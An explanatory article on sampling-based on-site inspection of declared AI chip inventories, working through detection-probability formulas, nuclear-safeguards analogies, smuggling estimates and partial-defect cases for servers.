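# Sampling-based on-site inspection of declared AI data-center inventories

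## What is a declared chip inventory, and why inspect only a sample of it?

A declared chip inventory is a list that a state or company submits to an outside body, giving the serial number and location of each AI chip it holds. In a sampling-based on-site inspection, inspectors test the list by visiting a random sample of the listed sites and checking that a random sample of the chips listed at those sites is there. Researchers have proposed this method since 2023 as a foundation for international agreements on AI. It resembles nuclear safeguards, in which international inspectors check the nuclear material that states declare, and financial audits, in which accountants test a company's stock records by counting part of the stock.

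### The hardware and the list

Inspectors would count accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors designed for training or running AI models, such as NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI250 and Google's TPUs. Accelerators sit inside servers, computers that typically hold eight of them along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Operators stack servers in racks, tall metal frames that stand in rows across the floor of a data center. To see a particular chip, an inspector therefore has to find the rack, then the server, then the chip's position inside it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that servers are easy to remove from their racks. An operator who did not want foreign inspectors in the building could take out the server's storage drives and ship it to a neutral site instead.

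Any agreement would have to specify which processors count. Shavit leaves out gaming cards such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 because the links between them are too slow for the largest training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) borrows the test in US export controls, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centers.

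The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with detailed rules for the list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft and a commentary. Under Article V, each party registers the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips and the connections between them. The first register is due within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days after that. A party must give 14 days' notice and get approval before it moves chips. A broken chip counts as working until the owner destroys it under supervision. Without the last two rules, an operator could explain away any empty slot by saying that the chip had moved last week or had burned out.

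### Why agreements would start from the location of chips

Governments mostly care about what people do with chips, and a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. Shavit observes that training a beneficial model and training a criminal one take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Chips still matter to verification because they are the only physical objects among the main inputs to AI, which are chips, data and algorithms. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes chips the easiest input to control verifiably. Chips also come from few places. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips.

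Nobody can examine what a chip is computing, or attach a monitoring device to it, without first finding it. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could rule out covert, dangerous AI development if they could account for nearly all AI chips and also verify that those chips were being used for something else. An inventory check helps only with accounting for the chips.

The premise could weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, which would shrink the size of cluster worth monitoring at the same rate. Their draft restricts algorithm research partly for this reason. Chips might also become able to report their own location securely, which would leave inspectors with less to do. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this was at least two years away, and a year later Scher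 and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

### The proposals

Shavit's paper set out the basic design, which aims to catch forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors would draw a random sample of an owner's chips, match each serial number against the one they had asked for, read the saved fingerprints, and look for physical tampering. The serial-number match also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. Inspectors need to find only one chip from each large run. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that 771 checks a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. The serial-number match could begin immediately, but the fingerprints require special firmware.

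In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how far the nuclear precedent applies to AI. He proposed that inspectors verify that monitoring mechanisms on the chips are present and intact. He roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation.

Scher and Thiergart's "low-tech" approach does not depend on special hardware. Countries report which data centers house AI chips, count the chips, and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If visits were too infrequent to detect chips being moved, cameras and perimeter controls would be added. They judged the approach technically feasible immediately but politically difficult, because states would have to admit foreign inspectors.

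Two reports in 2025 focus on how chips are used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to taps on network cables, power sensors and whistleblower programs. Under their scheme, much of the work at a declared site would be vetting and guarding devices. Harack and colleagues propose installing purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and building another data center that all sides trust. They rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Neither scheme can cover a data center that the verifying side does not know about, so both still need something like an inventory.

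The MIRI draft requires the most of inspectors. They would verify documents and inventories, watch transfers, and then stay to continuously check how the chips are used. Article V does not specify how many chips they should check, and the drafters describe many of their numbers as guesses.

As of early December 2026, no international agreement obliges a state to declare its AI chips or admit inspectors to count them. The closest diplomacy is between the United States and China, which agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official texts reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After a further summit in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed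 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The United States does restrict where American chips may go, and in November it issued a new rule on sales to data centers abroad, described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), but this national export control gives no other state a right to inspect anything.

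### An invented country

Since no real declaration exists, an invented one has to serve. The example country has declared 5,000,000 accelerators at 4,000 sites of three sizes.

| Type of site | Number of sites | Chips at each | Chips in total | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 50,000 | 2,500,000 | 50% |
| Medium | 450 | 4,000 | 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Small | 3,500 | 200 | 700,000 | 14% |
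| All | 4,000 | | 5,000,000 | 100% |

Half the chips sit in 50 buildings, while seven sites in eight are small and hold between them only a seventh of the stock.

Inspectors look for diversion, in which a country removes declared chips from their declared site but keeps reporting them there. The agreement sets a goal quantity, the number of missing chips that inspections must be able to detect. In the example, it is 50,000 chips, or 1 percent of the inventory. A country could divert that many by emptying one large site or by taking 1 percent of the chips at every site. Based on Shavit's figures, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of about 10^26 operations in roughly a month. They would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under six hours, so a treaty with that limit would need a much smaller goal quantity.

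### Why a small random sample can test a long list

Counting every chip would take a very large staff. Shavit supposes that one inspector might verify at least 1,000 chips a year, so counting the example country's chips every year would take up to 5,000 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's inspectors also read logs and look for tampering, and checking only serial numbers would be much faster. But a full count would still interrupt every data center in the country and bring outsiders close to every company's secrets, and during the count, chips could be moved from sites already counted to sites not yet counted.

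A sample avoids most of this because inspectors need to find only one missing chip, not all of them. Suppose the country has diverted 50,000 chips and the inspectors draw a serial number at random from the list. The chance that it belongs to a missing chip is one in a hundred, so a single draw would probably miss the diversion. But the chance of drawing at least one missing chip rises to a little under two in three after a hundred draws, and to about 95 in 100 after three hundred. The chance that inspections find at least one sign of diversion when the goal quantity is gone is called the detection probability. Each check is an attribute test, a yes-or-no question about one item, in this case whether the chip is there.

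The number of draws needed depends on the share of chips that are missing, and hardly at all on the length of the list. Three hundred draws would work just as well for a country with fifty million chips, provided that 1 percent of them were missing. If the goal quantity stayed at 50,000 while the inventory grew tenfold, the missing share would fall to one in a thousand and the inspectors would need about ten times as many draws. Shavit's table has the same pattern. A training run that takes 771 checks a year to catch among 100,000 chips takes about 77,000 among ten million, because the chips used for it are a smaller share of the total.

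Sampling can detect large shortfalls but will usually miss small ones. If only 50 chips were missing in the example country, a sample of 300 would include none of them more than 99 times in 100, so an agreement that required accounting for every chip would need another method. Three hundred chips drawn from the whole list would also be spread across roughly 185 sites, and travelling to them would take far more effort than checking the chips. Practical schemes therefore choose sites first and then chips within them, which changes how the odds of detection are calculated.

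The 95 percent figure holds only if the sample is random. Inspectors who choose for themselves favor the near aisle and racks at eye level, and an operator who noticed this would take chips from the far end of the hall. When every serial number is equally likely to be selected, an operator can't lower the chance of detection by choosing which chips to take, so the inspectors don't have to guess which ones a cheating operator would choose.

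The operator must also commit to the list before the draw and learn which chips were chosen as late as possible. On average, only three of the 300 chosen chips would be among the missing. An operator who had the serial numbers a week ahead could bring back those three, and inspectors would find every chip in the sample while 49,997 were still missing.

### Chips that are not on the list

Randomly sampling a declared inventory can test whether the declared chips are present, but not whether undeclared chips exist. Inspectors may happen to notice extra servers in a hall they visit, but a warehouse that appears on no list cannot be selected, however large the sample. Baker and colleagues also separate these two questions. One of their subgoals is to account for the use of known data centers, and another is to verify that no actor has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

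The IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system afterwards. For AI, finding undeclared chips would depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, supply-chain records and inspections of suspect sites. Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret data centers would help much, because AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. They would rather track each chip from the factory onward.

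Inspecting the declared chips still limits the ways a country can cheat. If inspectors are likely to detect diversion from declared sites, a secret project has to smuggle chips, make them covertly, or leave them off the first declaration. Leaving them off may be the easiest. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that millions of AI-relevant chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally, so inspectors would have no complete record to check a country's first declaration against.

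## How many chips must be checked to detect a given shortfall?

The claim that 300 random checks would catch a 1 percent shortfall about 95 percent of the time rests on a short calculation. If D of the N declared chips are missing and inspectors check n chips at random, the detection probability p is 1 minus the probability that all n chips are present.

### The formula

The chance that the first chip is present is (N − D)/N. Inspectors do not check the same chip twice, so after one present chip there are N − 1 left, of which N − D − 1 are present. The chance that the second chip is there too is therefore (N − D − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying the chances for all n draws gives

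1 − p = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the hypergeometric formula, which is exact. In *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, Wendelberger describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab, uses it to decide how many items of nuclear material to measure at each inventory.

The exact formula has one inconvenience, which is that nobody can rearrange it to give n directly, so a computer has to search for the answer. When the sample is tiny compared with the inventory, though, every fraction in the product is almost equal to 1 − D/N. The product then simplifies to

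1 − p ≈ (1 − D/N)^n

and taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − D/N)

This version assumes inspectors might draw the same chip twice, so it very slightly overstates how many chips they need to check, which is safer than understating it. The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections with a different approximation to the same exact formula.

In the example country D/N is 0.01, so a 50 percent chance of detection takes n = ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or 69 checks. A 90 percent chance takes 230 checks and a 95 percent chance takes 299. Food inspectors use the same arithmetic. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat and poultry, publishes a table of the number of samples needed to find at least one violation. For a 1 percent violation rate, *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* lists 230 samples for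 a 90 percent chance and a rounded 300 for a 95 percent chance.

| Share of chips missing | Chips missing in the example country | Checks for 50% detection | For 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500,000 | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 250,000 | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 6,932 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

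At a 1 percent shortfall, every additional 69 checks halve the chance of missing the diversion, so doubling the sample from 230 to 460 cuts that chance from 10 percent to 1 percent. If a country took 5,000 chips instead of 50,000, inspectors would need about 2,300 checks for the same 90 percent chance of detection, and each further tenfold cut in the missing share would require ten times as many checks.

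### Why the length of the list hardly matters

A long list needs no larger a sample than a short one with the same share of chips missing, because each draw has nearly the same chance of picking a missing chip. Suppose the inspectors in the example country have drawn 100 chips and found them all. Of the 4,999,900 chips they have not checked, 50,000 are missing, so the missing share has risen only from 1 percent to 1.00002 percent. If the list were ten times as long and 1 percent of it were missing, the odds on the next draw would be almost the same.

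At a small site, the draws do use up much of the list. If one of the example country's 200-chip sites is missing two chips, the shortfall is also 1 percent. After 100 checks that find every chip present, both missing chips must be among the other 100, so the chance that the next check finds one has doubled to 2 percent. The exact formula gives 155 checks for 95 percent detection, while the approximation gives 299, more chips than the site holds. Even 155 checks would cover more than three quarters of the site, which is one reason that demanding equal assurance at every small site would be wasteful.

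For its most sensitive material, Los Alamos wants 95 percent confidence of detecting a 3 percent defect rate. Under the laboratory's tables, according to Wendelberger, staff must measure 63 items out of 100, 94 out of 1,000, and 99 out of about 14,000. Wendelberger checked that the required sample is still 99 for ten million items.

### What happens when the stock grows

For a fixed goal quantity D, the sample must grow in proportion to the inventory N. When D is a small share of N, the required sample is about 2.3 × N/D for 90 percent detection and 3 × N/D for 95 percent. An agreement about AI would probably use a fixed goal quantity, because governments care about what a group of chips can do, and 50,000 chips can train the same model whether their owner has five million others or fifty million.

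Faster chips also increase the number of checks needed, because fewer of them are enough for the forbidden task. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a reference page by the research group Epoch AI, performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, and the computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the computing capacity of the whole stock also doubled every nine months, and the agreement defined its goal quantity as a fixed amount of computing power, the number of checks would double at the same rate. After three years it would be sixteen times as high, and the example country's 230 checks would become almost 3,700.

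The number of checks depends most on how small a shortfall inspectors need to detect. About 390 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in a month. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting within that month that 390 chips were missing from the example country, inspectors would need about 39,000 checks every month. Random sampling therefore suits agreements about very large training runs, but quickly becomes burdensome when the threshold is low.

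### Published estimates

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald applied this formula to chip smuggling in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, keep a registry of exported AI chips. Every two weeks, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby US trade office at short notice. The paper puts the stock of exported controlled chips at one million and sets 10,000 as the number of smuggled chips worth detecting, since a large training cluster needs thousands. For a 90 percent chance of detection, the formula gives 229 checks (229.1 before rounding, so a cautious inspector would make 230). To reach that level within any six-month period, BIS would need about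 460 checks a year, which the paper rounds to one chip in every 2,000.

That ratio stays the same as the stock grows, so the number of checks grows too. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers up to the end of 2025, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same figure. With 10,000 chips missing from that stock, the CNAS formula gives about 4,650 checks per six months, or 9,300 a year. BIS would face a smaller number because the worldwide stock includes chips that never left the United States, but an international agreement would have to cover chips wherever they are.

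Nine thousand checks a year is still modest. The harder problem is that the registry does not exist. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Three years after the CNAS paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still recommended that BIS create the registry and begin random return requests with a deadline of 24 to 48 hours.

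Smuggling since then appears to have been large enough for a small random sample to detect. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. If each equivalent is crudely counted as one chip, that is between 1.4 and 8 percent of the world's stock. With a complete registry, between 28 and 160 random requests would have had a 90 percent chance of reaching a smuggled chip.

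To see whether inspections could remain affordable, Baker assumed a far larger stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. His formula multiplies the CNAS one by the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the sample, which is once in his example. The stock is deliberately extreme, because even at $1,000 each, 2.5 billion chips would cost about as much as the world spends on research and development in a year. With 20.2 million chips and Baker's other assumptions, inspectors would need about 460 to 4,650 checks a year.

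### How time enters

The CNAS and Baker calculations treat a shortfall as a fixed number of chips that are absent throughout the period, but a real diversion can start partway through. If 10,000 chips disappear halfway through a six-month period, only half of the 229 checks can detect the loss, and the chance of detection by the end of the period is 68 percent instead of 90. The result is the same if the chips are removed steadily over the six months. If the chips stay missing, later checks can also detect the loss, and the chance of detection reaches 90 percent after six months of absence and 99 percent after a year.

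Shavit builds time into the formula directly. His inspectors look for the saved fingerprints of a forbidden training run. In each monitoring period they must check

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(a·T·C)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))) × Tm/T

chips, where H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number that one chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the owner has. The run needs H/(a·T) chips, so H/(a·T·C) is simply the guilty share of the stock, the equivalent of D/N. Tm is the length of the monitoring period, and f is the number of fingerprints a chip saves per day. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a guilty chip has saved at least one fingerprint during the period, since a chip without one looks innocent. The last factor, Tm/T, divides the work among the monitoring periods that the run spans.

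Shavit gives a figure of 771 checks a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s. A run of about 10^25 operations takes 115,000 chip-days, which is 314 chips working for a year, or 0.31 percent of the stock. The simple formula would give 733 checks. But if chips save one fingerprint every ten days on average and monitoring periods last 30 days, a chip used in the run has a 5 percent chance of having saved none. This raises the total to 771, or about 63 a month.

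An owner who finished the run within a single month would face only one round of checks, but would need about 3,800 chips, and 63 checks would still find at least one of them about 90 percent of the time. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps either, because half as many chips take twice as long and so face twice as many checks. The chance of detection therefore depends, in effect, on the run's total chip-days. Shavit calculated that stretching a run to as much as a hundred times its original length would lower the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

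The same trade-off applies to missing chips. If inspectors in the example country make 230 checks every six months, taking 50,000 chips for half a year carries the same 90 percent risk of detection as taking 25,000 for a full year. But a fingerprint stays on the chip after the run has ended, so Shavit's inspectors can find evidence of what a chip did weeks earlier. A presence check has no such record to rely on, so a chip that was away for five months and came back yesterday passes.

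The number of checks also depends heavily on the threshold. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations would take 232,000 checks a year. Baker's upper figure is only two and a half times that, for 250 times as many chips. Shavit's figure is high for its stock because a run of this size would occupy only about 106 of the faster chips for a year, roughly one in 95,000. With H100s, the number of checks would fall to a third.

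These sample sizes work only if inspectors draw from the right stock of chips. If an owner with 500,000 chips used 50,000 of them for a project, 22 checks would probably reveal it. But ten such owners acting together, perhaps under government orders, could contribute 5,000 chips each. An inspector who checked 22 chips at only one of them would then have a 20 percent chance of finding anything. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one large owner. Checking 22 chips at each of the ten would raise the chance of detection to 89 percent.

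### What a clean sample proves

If inspectors check 299 chips in the example country and find every one, a shortfall of 1 percent or more is unlikely, because it would have produced at least one empty slot in 95 out of 100 such samples. A smaller shortfall is still possible. Similarly, when Los Alamos staff find no defects, the laboratory states with 95 percent confidence that at least 97 percent of its most sensitive items are good.

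Solving the formula for the missing share gives the largest share still compatible with n clean checks at confidence level c. It is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), or about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After 299 clean checks, inspectors can say with 90 percent confidence that fewer than about 38,400 chips are missing, with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 50,000 are, and with 99 percent confidence that fewer than about 76,400 are. Because a government could quote whichever figure suited it, it would be better for the parties to agree on a confidence level before inspections begin.

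A clean sample is weak evidence against shortfalls smaller than the bound. A country that had removed 5,000 of its 5,000,000 chips would pass a 299-chip sample 74 percent of the time. If only one chip is missing, the exact formula reduces to 1 − p = (N − n)/N, and inspectors would have to check 4,750,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of detecting the shortfall.

The 95 percent confidence level is not the probability that the country is honest, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the inspection. Suppose an analyst thought there was a one in ten chance that the country had taken 50,000 chips, and otherwise expected it to have taken none. After the clean sample, that analyst should lower the chance to about one in 180. The same evidence should lead an analyst who began at even odds to a chance of about one in 21.

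Clean samples from successive visits together limit only the number of chips that were missing at every visit. Four clean quarterly samples of 299 chips each lower the 95 percent upper bound on that number to about 12,500. If a country diverted 40,000 chips after the third visit, only the fourth sample could have detected the diversion.

### Conditions for the arithmetic to hold

The formulas assume that inspectors are equally likely to check any declared chip. If a fifth of the example country's chips were in military buildings closed to inspectors, the country could take all 50,000 missing chips from those buildings, and no number of checks elsewhere would detect the shortfall. Equal chances may also be a poor choice when an inventory mixes different chips, because a cheat would take the newest and fastest ones and so need fewer of them. CNAS assumed that all chips were equally risky but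 suggested that BIS might check trusted cloud companies' chips less often.

They also assume that an inspector always recognizes a missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that people can forge serial numbers on chips and racks, and cite a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers used non-working replica servers with copied labels to deceive inspectors. If replicas fooled inspectors half the time, the example country would require 598 checks instead of 299, and if they always did, no sample would be large enough to detect the shortfall.

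Nobody must be able to move a chip into place between the draw and the check. The mail-in schemes prevent this by setting a deadline too short for a chip to return from a forbidden country. That is enough for export control but a looser test than visiting the site, because a chip hidden across town could reach the trade office in time.

Finally, an honest country can be sure of passing only if its list has no errors. If clerks had recorded the wrong location for one chip in a thousand, a sample of 299 would include at least one of these errors about 26 percent of the time, although nobody had diverted any chips.

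## What can be borrowed from nuclear inspections?

The IAEA made its first field inspection in 1962, and its statisticians have since developed detailed methods for checking a declared stock by sampling. An agreement on AI chips could adopt their sample-size formula almost unchanged, but their method for handling partly falsified items would need more adapting. That method matters for chips because a server can stay in its rack, switched on, with some of its accelerators removed.

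### How the IAEA chooses a sample size

States report how much nuclear material they hold and where, and plant operators list the individual items, such as fuel assemblies and drums of uranium powder. The IAEA's goal quantity is the significant quantity, which its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for other uranium.

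Inspectors sort the items into strata, which are groups with a similar physical form and chemical composition, and draw a separate sample from each. Suppose a stratum has N items that each hold the same amount of material, x. A state that wants the goal amount M must empty at least D = M/x items, rounded up to a whole number. If inspectors accept a chance β of missing this, they check

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

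items, again rounded up. The formula comes from following the missing items instead of the inspectors' draws. When inspectors check n of N items, any particular missing item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. All D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D, and setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The true chance of escape is slightly smaller, because once one missing item has escaped, the n checks fall on the N − 1 items that remain. The formula therefore asks for slightly too many checks.

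The IAEA (1982) technical manual on statistics applies the formula to a fuel factory with 12,000 items of 20 kg of uranium each. To take 1,500 kg, a state would have to empty 75 items, and inspectors need to check 470 for a 95 percent chance of finding an emptied one. In the example country, N is 5,000,000 and D is 50,000, which gives 300 checks, one more than the formula used so far gives. At a 200-chip site with two chips missing, the IAEA's formula gives 156 checks, one more than the exact answer, while the simpler formula gave more checks than the site has chips. The IAEA's formula would be the better choice wherever inspectors sample a short list.

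In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA statisticians Krieger and Burr found that the IAEA's sample-size formula never overstates the required sample by more than three items in any case that matters for safeguards. Wendelberger found that some approximations used in nuclear audits can also give samples that are too small, but Krieger and Burr's result rules this out for the IAEA's formula. Three extra items are a burden when each measurement takes several minutes under water, but they hardly matter when inspectors are checking serial numbers.

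The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. In the example country, a 20 percent chance would take only 23 checks. Inspectors need a high probability when they check spent reactor fuel before it goes into dry storage casks, because they cannot easily reach it afterward. The IAEA also aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, and a state that would suffer badly from being caught might not accept even a 20 percent risk.

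According to the glossary, the real chance of detection can be lower than the chosen level, because inspectors may not recognize a falsified item when they examine it.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA sorts falsified items by how much of the declared material is missing. An item with a gross defect is missing all or most of it, one with a partial defect still contains some fraction of it, and one with a bias defect is missing only a small fraction.

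A state that takes less from each item has to falsify more items to reach the same total. A random sample is then more likely to include a falsified item, but each one is harder to recognize. In one crude test from the 1982 manual, an inspector tips a container to feel whether it weighs about the right amount. If the quick test at the fuel factory missed any shortfall of up to 20 percent, a state could take a fifth of the uranium from 375 items instead of emptying 75. Inspectors would then need precise measurements, though only on 96 items.

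Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, calculated this for three instruments for inspecting spent fuel. Two view the faint blue light that the fuel gives off under water, and the third scans an assembly's gamma rays. Their example pond holds 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium, so four whole assemblies make a significant quantity. The last column shows how many assemblies inspectors must check with each instrument for a 90 percent chance of detection.

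| Instrument | Smallest removal it notices | Time per assembly | Assemblies to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Cerenkov Viewing Device | All the pins | 3 seconds | 172 |
| Digital Cerenkov Viewing Device | 30 percent of the pins | 1 minute | 543 |
| Passive Gamma Emission Tomography | A single pin | 7 minutes | 379 |

The sample sizes depend on how a well-informed state would cheat. It could get its 8 kg by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which stays just below the 30 percent that the digital viewer can notice. Only the gamma scanner could detect this, so inspectors must scan 379 assemblies. If the state instead took 95 pins from each of five assemblies, only the simplest viewer would miss it. To catch this, inspectors must check 922 assemblies with either of the better instruments, or 543 beyond the 379 already scanned. Finally, the state could empty four assemblies completely.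 Any instrument would detect this, but with only four falsified assemblies in the pond, inspectors must check 1,094 to have a 90 percent chance of including one.

The whole plan takes about 53 hours of measuring, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. Aiming for a 50 percent chance of detection would take 17 hours. Checking every assembly with the quickest instrument does not solve the problem. In a similar pond of 2,000 assemblies, inspectors who scanned 20 and checked the rest with only the quickest instrument would have about a 3 percent chance of catching a state that took all but one pin from each assembly it tampered with.

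Bias defects are the hardest to find one item at a time, because every measurement has some error. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) reports that the IAEA treats an item as defective when it measures more than three standard deviations below its declared value. With an instrument whose standard deviation is 5 percent, an item that is 15 percent short fails this test only half the time. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes another method, in which inspectors average the difference between declared and measured values over the whole sample and multiply it by the number of items in the stratum. Random errors partly cancel in the average, so a small shortfall in many items becomes visible, but an error that affects every measurement in the same direction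 remains however many items inspectors measure.

### When items or thefts are unequal

The formula treats every item in a stratum as holding the same amount of material. In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, Jaech and Donoho (1989) called this assumption "generally invalid to some extent" and derived adjusted sample sizes. In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) modeled a state that empties as few items as it can, so the number emptied depends on how the masses happen to vary.

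Chips vary in speed. Suppose a tenth of the example country's chips are three times as fast as its average chip, and the goal quantity is the computing power of 50,000 average chips. The country could reach it by taking 16,667 of the fast chips, and a random sample of 300 chips from the whole list would include at least one of the chips taken 63 percent of the time instead of 95.

Putting the fast chips in their own stratum fixes this without adding any checks. The IAEA's formula gives 90 checks among the 500,000 fast chips and 210 among the rest, for the same total of 300. The IAEA manual shows that, in general, splitting an inventory into strata leaves the total almost unchanged, because the number of checks in each stratum is almost exactly proportional to the total material in it.

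The manual also shows that taking part of the goal quantity from each stratum does not help a state escape detection, even though each sample is then less likely to reveal the diversion. If a state takes a fraction f of the goal quantity from a stratum, the chance that inspectors miss it there is β^f. The fractions add up to one, so multiplying these chances gives β. A country that took half the goal quantity of chips from each of two strata would have a 22 percent chance of escaping detection in either one, but only a 5 percent chance of escaping in both.

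The proof is approximate because states can only falsify whole numbers of items. For a pond with two classes of fuel, Krieger and colleagues found that samples large enough to give a 90 percent chance of detecting diversion from either class alone gave an 88 percent chance when a state took 2 kg from one class and 6 kg from the other. Seven more measurements in each class were enough to bring the chance back to 90 percent.

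The IAEA's plans also assume that a state takes the same amount from every item it falsifies. Krieger and colleagues tried an unequal case, with 4 pins taken from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10 others. A plan designed for 50 percent detection would have caught this at least 85 percent of the time. They left open whether equal removal is always the state's best choice. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), by researchers at the IAEA and three US institutions, tested the equal-removal assumption and found "significant complexity" in how well measurements for partial defects work.

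### From fuel assemblies to servers

A server is the closest data-center equivalent of a fuel assembly because it holds a fixed number of valuable parts that can be removed separately. A missing server, or a dummy with nothing of value inside, is a gross defect. A server with some of its accelerators removed or swapped for weaker ones is a partial defect.

If the example country keeps all its accelerators in servers that hold eight each, it has 625,000 servers, and a diversion of 50,000 accelerators would affect the following numbers of servers.

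| Accelerators taken from each server | Servers falsified | Servers to check for 50% detection | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,250 | 70 | 231 | 300 |
| 7 | 7,143 | 61 | 202 | 263 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 35 | 116 | 150 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 18 | 58 | 75 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 9 | 29 | 38 |

A country that took two accelerators from each server it opened would have to tamper with four times as many servers as one that removed whole servers, so inspectors would need only a quarter as many checks to find a affected server. But they would have to count the accelerators in each of the 75 servers they checked, because a server missing two accelerators would look normal from the aisle.

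Inspectors can't plan for only 75 checks, because the country chooses how many accelerators to take. If inspectors had just two tests, a glance at the rack and a full count inside the server, the country's best plan would be to leave one accelerator in each server and take the other seven. For a 95 percent chance of detection, inspectors would then need to open 263 servers and could glance at the other 37, so the quick test would save them little work.

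A moderately good test would reduce the work much more. If a power reading could reliably show that two or more of a server's eight accelerators were missing, inspectors would have to open only 38 servers, to check for the removal of single accelerators, and could take power readings from the other 262. The effect is similar in the fuel ponds. For the pond of 2,000 assemblies, each holding 4 kg of plutonium, Krieger and colleagues calculated that inspectors would need 1,072 slow scans if their only other instrument was the simplest viewer, but 560 if they had the digital one.

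Inspectors could also draw individual accelerators from the list and check only those. That would take 300 checks for 95 percent detection, regardless of how the missing accelerators were distributed among the servers. But once a server is open, counting the other seven accelerators takes little extra time. If two accelerators were missing from each of 25,000 servers, inspectors who did full counts of 300 servers would have about a five-in-a-million chance of finding none missing.

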